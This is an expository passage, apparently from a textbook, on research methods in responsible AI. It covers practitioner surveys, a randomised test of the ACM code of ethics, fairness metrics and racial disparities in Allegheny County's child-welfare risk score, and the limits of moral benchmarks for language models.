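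Surveys can compare large groups on the same question, which a few dozen interviews cannot. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed 743 people whose demographics matched the US census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and 175 AI practitioners. Respondents chose five values, then read about four AI systems, which predicted disease, judged loan applicants, matched advertisements to viewers and recommended films. They rated how important particular values were for a system and chose between conflicting values, for instance by deciding whether developers should collect more sensitive data to make predictions more accurate. The researchers had tested their explanations of the values on 320 people and replaced "non-maleficence", which participants did not understand well, with "safety".

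On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They chose fairness more often than the public did, while the public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance. An interviewer who spoke only to practitioners could learn why they care about fairness, but not that their priorities differ from those of the people who will use their products.

The figures for the public are more reliable than those for practitioners, since nobody has a complete list of AI practitioners from which to draw a random sample. Even if the 175 practitioners had been a random sample, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with less than 4 for the 743 members of the public. The researchers took their 12 values from published guidelines and research priorities, so a concern missing from those sources could not rank first.

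Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, told Ali and colleagues that the people most invested in ethics work come from marginalised groups, because the work "hits differently" for someone who has experienced discrimination. In the survey, women and Black respondents did rate the values as more important than others did. But people who reported experiences of discrimination did not prioritise fairness more than others, whereas politically liberal respondents did. Ayesha's account and the survey could both be right, since she was describing the colleagues who push hardest and the survey measured preferences across whole groups. Neither would justify a manager expecting a particular Black engineer to take on the fairness work.

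### A randomised test of a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, says its code of ethics is meant as a basis for ethical decision making. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether the code influences decisions.

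They had begun by interviewing six software engineering researchers about ethical decisions, first in general and then by going through the code's principles. They concluded that people might not remember such decisions or might not want to discuss them face to face. So they wrote vignettes based on posts in a programmers' forum and adapted others from an earlier experiment. Two of the vignettes resembled real scandals. In one, an engineer could download his employer's code to work on at home, as in the dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving cars. The other concerned software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's did on diesel emissions.

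The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told about half of each group, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". Conscientious developers may be more likely to read a code, so without random assignment the code could look effective even if it had no effect.

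The ACM code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any vignette, for students or professionals. In the vignette about downloading code, 41 of the 49 professionals who saw the ACM code chose to stay at work instead, as did 47 of the 56 who did not see it (84% in both groups). In the test-cheating vignette, 21 of the 49 who saw the code and 21 of the 56 who did not were willing to build the software. In an announcement by NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Emerson Murphy-Hill said they were "unable to find any effect of the code of ethics" on developers' decisions.

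In another vignette about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 28 of the 56 without it. This gap of 21 percentage points did not meet the researchers' standard, which was stricter than the usual 5% threshold because the study made 22 comparisons, 11 for students and 11 for professionals. If the code had no effect, about one of the 22 would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance.

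The study could also have missed a real effect. With groups of 49 and 56 people, an ordinary test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 27 percentage points. Correcting for 22 comparisons lowers that chance. If the code of ethics moved one developer in ten towards the better choice, this experiment would probably not have shown it. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that more participants might produce significant results.

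The control group was also told that the company valued strong ethical standards. The experiment therefore tested whether the ACM code adds anything to a general commitment to ethics, and cannot show how either compares with not mentioning ethics. It also did not test other uses of a code, such as helping developers refuse requests they already think are wrong. Pointing to a published rule may make refusing easier, but participants only answered a questionnaire and did not have to refuse a manager's request.

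News of the Volkswagen scandal may have influenced the students more than the code of ethics did. Afterwards, 19 students mentioned the scandal, and none of them had chosen to build the test-cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers suggest that linking decisions to well-known scandals could help. But the comparison was not randomized, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

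The researchers note that they measured intentions, which may not match what people do. Like other vignettes, these identified the moral problem for participants, who risked nothing by their answers, whereas Dave thought he could lose a great deal by stopping a launch. It is therefore easier to choose well on a questionnaire than at work. If reading the code has little effect on questionnaire answers, reading alone probably has little effect at work, where people also have deadlines to meet.

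The experiment was a version of one that Margaret Anne Cleek and Sherry Lynn Leonard published in 1998, which found that corporate codes had no significant effect on business students. Several other studies outside computing had found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code. No direct replication with developers seems to have followed. Experiments are still rare in research on responsible AI, so it is unclear whether most company training courses, checklists and guidelines change decisions.

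### Who answers, and what they leave out

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 150 people they contacted. Many of the others declined, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because their company's lawyers advised against it. If 20 of the 25 participants had described being punished for raising concerns, the number punished among all 150 could have been anywhere from 20 to 145.

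The people missing from the interviews could change the findings in either direction. People who have a grievance or have already left have a reason to talk, so the interviews may be too negative. But the people with the most serious stories may also have the most to lose, and four of the 25 interviewees would not let the researchers record them. The choice of firms can also bias a study. *Tech Ethics, Organizational Values, and Ethical Work* (Maile, Brooks and colleagues, 2025) is a qualitative study of five digital technology businesses based in the UK, and firms with little to hide may be more willing to take part.

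People who do agree to talk also want to look good. A director called Siva, who did not work in ethics, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, because it was "well-managed" and such problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. An interviewer can notice such a contradiction, but it is harder to tell when a participant is just giving the expected answer, which has changed over time. In 2019 a developer could admit to never having thought about fairness and lose little. Once the company has published its principles, the same admission is embarrassing, so some of the rise in awareness may only show that people have learned what to say.

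A questionnaire reduces this pressure. Of the 105 professionals in the experiment on the ACM code, 42 said they would build software that cheats a test. Fewer would probably have said so to an interviewer. But questionnaires have their own selection problems. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of their 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and relied largely on respondents' own word that they worked on AI.

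Earlier researchers had interviewed practitioners who favoured public participation in AI, and found that they knew the best practices but rarely reported using them at work. Kallina and colleagues therefore asked people to answer most questions about one specific system they had worked on, because it is easier to say that a company should consult the public than to invent an occasion when it did. Interviewers could ask about conduct in the same way.

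To protect participants, Ali and colleagues changed their names and concealed their employers, so readers cannot compare Siva's account with what the critics found. Diane Vaughan, by contrast, could check what NASA's managers said against documents written before the Challenger accident.

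## A risk score for child welfare calls: fairness metrics and the people affected

In child protection, the choice of fairness metric can affect which families an investigator visits. Since August 2016, officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a computer model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, the model gives a risk score from 1 to 20. Researchers have measured how the score affects Black and white families, watched the staff who use it, and asked parents whether such tools should exist.

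### What the score predicts

Pennsylvania requires its counties to investigate every report that alleges abuse as state law defines it. For other reports, which mainly allege neglect, county staff called screeners decide whether to investigate. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 of these reports from 2010 to 2019. Screeners sent 44% of them for investigation, and a child entered foster care within three months in about 9% of the investigated cases.

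Screeners could already look up a family in the county's linked records, but they had little guidance on how to use what they found. The model draws on the same records, which cover earlier child protection cases, courts, jail and other county services. The first version used more than 100 factors for each child, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018). Race is not one of the factors.

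That version predicted whether a court would remove a child from home within two years if the county investigated, and whether someone would report the child again within two years if it did not. Since late 2018 the model has predicted only removal. The county also stopped using public assistance records and added birth records.

Screeners see one score per report, the highest for any child in the household. Reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so those families have more chances of a high score, even though the model does not use race.

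If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice in place of the number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor decides otherwise. A low score in a household without young children produces a recommendation not to investigate, which staff can overrule more easily. Investigators never see the score, so it can affect removals only by changing which families they visit.

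### Removal as a proxy for harm

The model has to be trained on an outcome that appears in the records, and neglect often leaves no record. Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal within two years. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The tool therefore uses removal to measure harm, which raises Jacobs and Wallach's question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent.

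One argument for using removal as the proxy is that it requires a court order, so it depends on more than one official's suspicion. The tool's developers also found that children with higher scores on the second version had higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries, and hospitals do not decide whom the county investigates. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) explains that the county dropped the other outcome, a repeated report, partly because it was only weakly linked to serious abuse and neglect.

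Screeners interviewed for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) had doubts about both outcomes, repeated reports and court removal. They described former partners who repeatedly report each other out of spite when there is no neglect. One caseworker said that most removals follow conflicts between parents and children, such as a teenager refusing to go home, though Cheng and colleagues did not check this against the records. Others pointed out that many children face real danger but are not removed by a court.

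Another caseworker noted that the county's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the county can remove a child. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) treats this as a general problem for such scores. Suppose two children live in equally unsafe homes and the county investigates only one. If it removes that child, the records will show a correct warning in that case and no danger in the other. A model trained on such records partly learns which homes the county has investigated.

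This matters for race because the county may not scrutinize Black and white families equally. About half of the neglect reports involve a Black child, though Black people make up 13.5% of the county's population. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research that attributes much of the national gap to poverty and real differences in the risk of maltreatment. They also cite Jason Baron and colleagues, who found in Michigan that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children who faced the same potential for future maltreatment. Both explanations could be true, in which case some of the difference in removals reflects danger and some reflects how officials treat families, but the model is trained on removals without separating the two.

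### Why the fairness metrics conflict

A model can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a family in which the predicted outcome never happens, or fail to flag one in which it does. The main fairness metrics compare these mistakes between groups:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share flagged among families without the outcome.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share not flagged among families with the outcome.
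- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged families that have the outcome.
- Statistical parity holds when the model flags the same share of each group.

The base rate, p, is the share of a group that has the outcome, whether flagged or not. Here is an invented example with 3,000 families in each group and base rates far higher than those in Allegheny County:

| | Group 1 (p = 0.5) | Group 2 (p = 0.2) |
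|---|---|---|
| Families with the outcome | 1,500 | 600 |
| Correct flags | 1,050 | 420 |
| Wrong flags | 700 | 280 |
| PPV | 1,050/1,750 = 60% | 420/700 = 60% |
| FNR | 450/1,500 = 30% | 180/600 = 30% |
| FPR | 700/1,500 ≈ 47% | 280/2,400 ≈ 12% |
| Share flagged | 58% | 23% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model misses the same share of cases. Yet a family without the outcome is four times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2. This follows from the formula

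FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

To see why, consider a group of N families, of whom pN have the outcome. The model correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 60% means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. The product of these two quantities is the number of wrong flags, and dividing it by the (1 − p)N families without the outcome gives the false positive rate. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model makes no wrong flags.

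Alexandra Chouldechova, who later worked on the Allegheny tool, published this result in 2017 in work on scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem for risk scores in 2016. They showed that a score can't mean the same thing in each group and also give people with the same outcome equal average scores across groups, unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

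Adjusting the model to remove one inequality creates another. Suppose the designers want the false positive rate in group 1 to match group 2's 12%. If they keep the false negative rate at 30%, 86% of the flags in group 1 must be correct, compared with 60% in group 2, so a flag would be stronger evidence of the outcome in group 1. If they keep PPV at 60%, the model must flag so few families in group 1 that it misses about 82% of those with the outcome.

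The theorem shows that the metrics conflict, but not which one is just. A parent who looks after a child adequately has most reason to care about the false positive rate, and a child in danger about the false negative rate. Screeners need equal PPV if a score of 18 is to mean the same thing for every family. Residents of a neighbourhood with a long history of investigations may care most about how many of its families the model flags. Choosing between these concerns requires a moral argument about the harm of each mistake and who should bear it.

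Flaws in the proxy also carry over to all four metrics. Suppose that a fifth of the outcomes in group 1 were removals that officials would not have sought for a group 2 family in the same circumstances. Then only 840 of the 1,050 flags counted as correct would indicate the danger the model is supposed to find. The true PPV would be 840/1,750, or 48%, but the recorded PPV would still be 60%.

### Measuring the racial gap

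Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' decisions with a hypothetical rule under which the county would have automatically investigated every report with a score of 15 or more. They used county data on children reported from January 2015 to May 2018. The county has always left the final decision to staff.

Shortly before the paper's publication, the county told the researchers that the data sometimes listed one child under several identifiers and that it excluded cases differently in its own analysis. The researchers repeated their calculations with corrected data in *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). These are the corrected shares of children in reports that screeners sent, or the rule would have sent, for investigation:

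| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the corrected data, the score alone would still have more than doubled the gap, which in the original data was 20 points for the score alone and 9 for screeners using it. But the score no longer came out as more accurate than the screeners, a result that supporters of such tools rely on, after the rules for cleaning the data changed. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the child was removed within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate counted as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the score was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. The corrected figures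 were 48.4% and 50.4%, and the researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

Neither figure measures accuracy very well. When the score and the screeners disagreed, the researchers could see only the outcome of the screeners' decision. They also found that screeners were mostly not trying to predict removal. The *Extended Analysis* compares scoring them on it to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing".

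Rittenhouse and colleagues studied whether the racial gap in investigations shrank when screeners began using the tool in August 2016. They compared reports about Black and white children before and after that date, and classified a report as being about Black children if it involved at least one Black child. Before the tool, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with similar allegations and the same score, the gap fell by 3.1 points from 6.4, or about half.

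Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. Nearly all of these reports now go to an investigator by default, which leaves screeners little opportunity to treat families differently. This reduction lasted, but the overall gap fell sharply in the first year and then rose partway back. The tool also reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size. That estimate uses abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, as a comparison group, and it is statistically significant only at the 10% level.

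The two teams' main findings are compatible. A score's recommendations can be more unequal than people's own decisions and still make those decisions more equal, if people follow the score mainly in cases where they used to be inconsistent. But the before-and-after changes differ in size. The corrected data in the *Extended Analysis* show a fall of only 0.7 points, from 7.8 to 7.1. That analysis counts children instead of reports, covers a shorter period and does not adjust for changes in the kinds of allegation.

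Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that mistakes became less common for both races. The share of all reports that the county did not investigate and that were followed by a child's removal within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black children. They call these false negative rates, but the theorem's formula requires the rate among only the families with the outcome, so these figures cannot be used in it. Investigations that found no substantiated allegation fell from 21.7% to 17.8% of reports about white children and from 24.8% to 20.2% of reports about Black children.

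Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool and still work with the county, which they disclose. Their method is open to inspection, and the *Extended Analysis*, written by people independent of the developers, reports a result in the same direction on the gap in investigations. The claim that the tool improved the welfare of both groups warrants more caution, because it depends on how much harm an unnecessary investigation does, which the study did not measure.

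Earlier work was less favourable. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports the findings of Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, two Stanford researchers the county had hired. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose for children whom the county investigated and may have fallen slightly for the others; the racial gap in investigations narrowed, but the racial gap in accuracy may have widened. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* adds that the researchers saw no noticeable effect on consistency between screeners. Using data covering a longer period, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial gaps varied less among 29 screeners after the tool was introduced.

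*Better Together?* (2025), by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomised trial of a similar tool outside Allegheny County. When teams could see the score, fewer children were hospitalised for injuries, and racial gaps in contact with child protection narrowed, especially among low-risk children. Because access to the score was random, some other reform could not have caused these differences. No one has run such a trial in Allegheny County, where all screeners got the tool at once. The trial gives limited guidance there, because only 4% of the children in the system it studied were Black, while half of the county's reports involve a Black child.

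### How screeners overrode the score

The case data show that screeners often disagreed with the score, but not why. Cheng and colleagues therefore visited the county's intake office in July 2021. They watched nine caseworkers and four supervisors at work for about three hours at a time, asked them to think aloud, and then interviewed them.

Screeners told the researchers that the score did not take the allegation itself into account. One caseworker reviewed a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The model recommended no investigation, but the caseworker wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and repeated one from an earlier report. In another case the score was 20, mainly because the family had a long record with the county and had used its behavioural health services more than fifty times. The child was already in custody,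 so the caseworker saw no point in a home visit.

The age of information also mattered. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post by one of the researchers, describes a worker who looked at a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

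Six caseworkers and three supervisors thought that the score was too high for families with long county records and too low for families without them. The county's data don't show therapy that parents pay for privately. Because Black families appear in these records more often, a screener who corrected for the length of a record would also narrow the racial gap, even without thinking about race. Five caseworkers did consider race, and said that people report Black families too readily. One remembered a white boy who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had never made a report.

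The screeners were also concerned with immediate danger. They asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds and whether the caregiver was drunk. A supervisor distinguished safety, which is immediate, from risk, which is long-term. The model predicts whether an event will happen within two years, and several workers thought this had little to do with the decision in front of them.

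Nobody could have learned this from the case data, but the interviews don't prove that these habits narrowed the gap. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis. They counted decisions from 2016 to 2018 but interviewed screeners in 2021, when a later version of the tool was in use. They also showed participants the figures on racial disparity before asking about them, which may have encouraged explanations that reflected well on the staff. Some participants may also have been wrong about how the tool worked. One caseworker said being on welfare raised a family's score, but the county reported in a 2018 document that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, and the later version no longer uses those records.

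For part of the tool's first year and a half, a technical fault caused it to show screeners some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been. Screeners had followed the displayed score less often when it was wrong, although they could not have known about the fault. The screeners' other information was evidently good enough to make them doubt some incorrect scores, which supports what they told the interviewers about using their own judgment.

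Caseworkers' conversations with one another show similar behaviour. Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, so no interviewer had asked them to justify anything. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their decision, they said it gave too much weight to the past or lacked context, and they rarely changed the decision. They showed no sign of objecting to such tools on principle. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, largely the same team as Cheng and colleagues, also observed and interviewed screeners at the Allegheny County agency for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). How much the screeners relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family, what they thought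 of the tool, and pressure from the organisation.

The two research teams draw different lessons about that pressure. Cheng and colleagues warn that strong defaults may discourage useful disagreement, and screeners' disagreement did keep the gap well below what the score alone would have produced. Rittenhouse and colleagues credit the high-risk default with much of the narrowing of the gap, since it led the county to investigate high-scoring white families whom screeners would previously have left alone. Even with the default, supervisors still used discretion. While the first version was in use, they declined to investigate 21% of the children whose reports the tool had marked for mandatory investigation.

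### What parents objected to

Most of the research so far takes the tool's purpose as given. In 2019 Anna Brown and colleagues, who included the tool's developers, reported on workshops they ran while working with a child welfare agency. They asked 83 people, including parents with experience of the child welfare system, agency staff and service providers, about particular design choices. Participants' discomfort with algorithms came largely from their existing distrust of the system.

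*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes seven online workshops, held without an agency's involvement, on whether these tools should exist at all. The 35 participants were mostly parents whom an agency had investigated and people who worked in the system. In each workshop, the researchers explained how the tools work, discussed their advantages and disadvantages with participants, and asked them to design something better.

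Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. When asked, 26 said they did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one said they did. Many saw investigation itself as the problem. One mother said that investigators had stripped her child and searched her kitchen cabinets. Another had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and the agency investigated her and took her child. She expected that with a risk score, parents would also have to "fight this computer system".

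A smaller racial gap may not be progress if investigations harm families. The tool narrowed the gap in Allegheny County partly by increasing investigations of high-scoring white families. People who think investigations protect children will welcome this, but a parent who thinks they mostly punish poor families may see the same harm spread more evenly. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool probably improved welfare, because missing a case of serious maltreatment does great harm and an investigated family may receive services. The parents in the workshops would give much more weight to the harm of an investigation. People have to judge how bad each kind of mistake is, because a fairness metric only counts them.

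Some participants interpreted the data as evidence about the child welfare system, while the model uses it as evidence about the family. A former foster child who ran a private agency said a family's six past cases show six times the agency failed to help: "It's measuring the system." Participants suggested using the records to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and the people who make reports, or giving money directly to families. Several would accept using predictions to decide who gets help with housing or childcare, but others feared that asking for help would expose families to more surveillance. A minority thought a tool with the right data could reduce individual bias while larger reforms were under way.

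These workshops show what people object to, but they can't show how common the objections are in Pittsburgh. Most participants lived in New York or California, and the researchers recruited 13 of them through an organisation for affected parents, whose members had reason to be critical. Participants took the survey before and after the workshop and their opinions did not change significantly, so the discussion probably did not create the opposition. Only one participant was a former foster youth, one was an adoptee, and none were under 18. Children whom the county fails to protect have the most to lose from a false negative, and they are almost entirely absent from this research.

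Researchers can also ask people directly what they consider fair. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes interviews in which participants examined a model's predictions on a screen and answered questions about them. This method lets people without statistical training say which mistakes trouble them, but it starts from a model that someone has already chosen to build.

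### The county's replies and the tool in 2026

The county mainly replies that critics should compare the tool with what it replaced. Screeners had no structured risk assessment before 2016. Erin Dalton, the department's director, told reporters that staff should not have to make around 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information", according to a news digest from NCJA, a criminal justice association. The tool's developers dismiss Cheng's comparison with the score alone as "purely theoretical", since the county never meant to let the tool decide. That is a fair point about the county's practice, but other agencies can still use the comparison to see what they would risk by automating the decision to save money.

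Allegheny County DHS says that the tool "is reducing, not increasing, racial disparities". It reports that the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports fell by 83% and the gap in removals among investigated reports by 73%. Rittenhouse and colleagues report smaller reductions, of 65% for the highest-risk reports and about half for removals. Their removal figure covers all reports, so it is not quite equivalent to the county's. Both sources show the gaps narrowing, but quoting the county's page would overstate the effect.

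The county also commissioned an ethical review from Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, who found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. That argument is weaker now that the corrected data no longer show that the score is more accurate than screeners, even at predicting the outcomes it was trained on. The reviewers could still rely on later evidence that screeners make fewer mistakes with the tool than without it.

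The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group argued in 2023 audits that policy choices hidden in the tool's design disadvantage some families. The Associated Press reported that year that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against parents with disabilities. Oregon stopped using a similar tool over concerns about its effect on Black families, California abandoned a plan for one partly for the same reason, and Illinois dropped a tool built by a private company, according to an Associated Press review republished by the Pulitzer Center.

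Allegheny County still uses its tool in 2026 and advises other governments that are considering one. Rittenhouse and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to places without a similar default for high scores. Among reports about children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment, the county's screeners were still 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to investigate when the child was Black, down from 9 to 10 points before the tool. The score also doesn't affect whether people make a report in the first place, such as whether a dentist reports a white boy with ruined teeth.

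## Testing the morality of language models

Researchers could at least compare the child welfare score with a recorded event, a child's removal from home, but when someone asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague for a small theft, no later event will show whether its moral opinion was right. Chatbots run on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text. People already ask these models for moral advice, and companies increasingly let them act without a person checking each step. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how well the models handle moral questions, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule.

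### Items, labels and a scoring rule

Early moral benchmarks tested models' verdicts. ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, scores a model by the share of short written scenarios it judges in agreement with labels from human annotators. An invented item might read, "I told my neighbour I had fed her cat, but I had forgotten." Five annotators decide whether the speaker did wrong, and if four say yes, "wrong" becomes the correct answer.

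A majority label doesn't show how divided the annotators were. Suppose five annotators all agree on 70 of 100 items and split three to two on the other 30. A person who sides with the minority on every split item and matches the label on the rest scores 70%, although two of the five annotators agreed with them on each split item. Someone who gets 30 of the unanimous items wrong, perhaps by approving of cruelty, and matches the label on the rest also scores 70%.

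In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues used people's moral judgments to train Delphi, a system that gave verdicts on situations nobody had labelled. Such a system answers immediately, even if the answer depends on a fact missing from the question. A later project, ClarifyDelphi, developed a system that asks for the missing facts first.

### The argument that no ethics benchmark is possible

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can show whether an AI system is ethical. Benchmarks for recognising objects in pictures also contain mistakes, with an average of 3.3% wrong labels in some of the most widely used datasets. Anyone can correct a wrong label by looking at the picture again, but looking again at a moral scenario only adds another opinion.

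The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors to judge crash dilemmas. A developer could score a car's software by how often it agrees with the visitors, but the score would measure how closely the software matches the average visitor. Treating it as a measure of right conduct would mean deriving an "ought" from an "is".

LaCroix and Luccioni think dilemmas make especially poor test items, because philosophers design them to have no agreed answer. In one well-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you intervene. In the first version you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person, and in the second you can stop it only by pushing a heavy person off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian would sacrifice one person in both versions, but a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because pushing uses a person merely as a means. The pair is useful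 because it exposes this disagreement, which a benchmark hides by marking one answer correct.

Their most general objection is that tests with correct answers assume moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them, and also assume that people can find out which are true. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that all moral claims are false.

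This shows that test makers cannot take moral truth for granted, but not that a benchmark is impossible. A benchmark might also include only cases on which every serious theory agrees, such as torturing a child for fun. That would identify a monstrous model but could not rank two ordinary ones.

LaCroix and Luccioni add that benchmarking would fail even if moral truths existed, because no dataset covers the world's endless rare situations. That is equally true of tests for doctors and drivers, which we still find useful. LaCroix and Luccioni point out that a system acting in the world can hurt someone when it meets an unfamiliar situation, whereas a chess program can only lose a game. This is a good reason not to infer safety from a high score, but the score may still be informative.

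The point about labels still holds despite these replies. A benchmark that uses crowdworkers' labels measures agreement with those crowdworkers and should be named accordingly. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend speaking of "values" instead of "ethics", because people who talk about values have to say whose they mean.

### What a test can measure without agreed answers

*Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, found 69 studies since 2020 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one looked at verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Only 10 tested whether a judgment was reasonable, meaning within the range that thoughtful people could defend, and 28 measured consistency. Snoswell and colleagues want more tests of both.

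A consistency test does not require knowing which moral judgments are correct. The tester changes something morally irrelevant, such as the order of the options, and checks whether the verdict changes. Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. But a model that always gives the same terrible answer would pass a consistency test, and the test does not show whether a model changes its verdict when a relevant fact changes, as a good judge should. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this ability by Wu and colleagues, who wrote 3,302 dilemmas that escalate over five stages. As the stakes rose, the strength of the models' preferences shifted, while their ranking of values mostly stayed the same.

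A test can also measure agreement with a stated code. Suppose a hospital forbids its chatbot to tell relatives a diagnosis without the patient's consent. A tester could write 200 requests, some urgent or disguised, and count how often the chatbot reveals a diagnosis. The count would measure how well the chatbot follows the rule, but not whether the rule is right. Some cases would still need interpretation, such as when a relative already knows half the diagnosis.

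Nearly all the studies in the survey have a weakness that Snoswell and colleagues call moral packaging. The scenario writers had already picked out the morally relevant facts, so the model did not have to notice them. Snoswell and colleagues count only one study that made models find those facts in a raw stream of information, and only three that tested whether a model knows when it needs to ask for more. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make the same complaints in *Discerning What Matters*, though the two papers share several authors.

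### A high score on the Defining Issues Test

Scoring reasons seems to avoid the need for an agreed verdict, and psychologists already had a test that scores them, the Defining Issues Test. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave it to seven models. As with engineering students, the P score rises when a respondent ranks principled considerations above rules and self-interest. They used five of the original dilemmas and wrote four new ones, which the models could not have seen in training. In one, a teacher in India must decide whether to rent a house on condition that he hides his meat-eating from his vegetarian neighbours. They presented each dilemma in 48 versions, with the considerations and possible answers in different orders, in case a model favoured whatever came first.

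GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, averaged 55.68, within the range of 53 to 63 that surveys report for graduate students. College students and average adults score between 40 and 46. The older GPT-3 scored 29.84, close to the 30.56 that random ranking would produce, and it often chose the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content.

GPT-3's P score of about 30 matches that of senior high school pupils, while junior high school pupils score about 20. Pupils who score below chance are choosing lower-stage considerations on purpose, so their low scores are evidence of how they think. GPT-3's score is not, because a P score places respondents on the scale only if they have understood the considerations.

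A high score is also hard to interpret. A model may weigh principles as a thoughtful graduate student does, or it may have learned from its training text that appeals to rights and justice sound best. Companies also adjust models using people's ratings of answers, and raters may like such appeals. Decades of research link people's scores to their education and conduct, but that evidence does not carry over to a system that learned differently. Tanmay and colleagues themselves say that known criticisms of the test are reason enough not to take the scores at face value.

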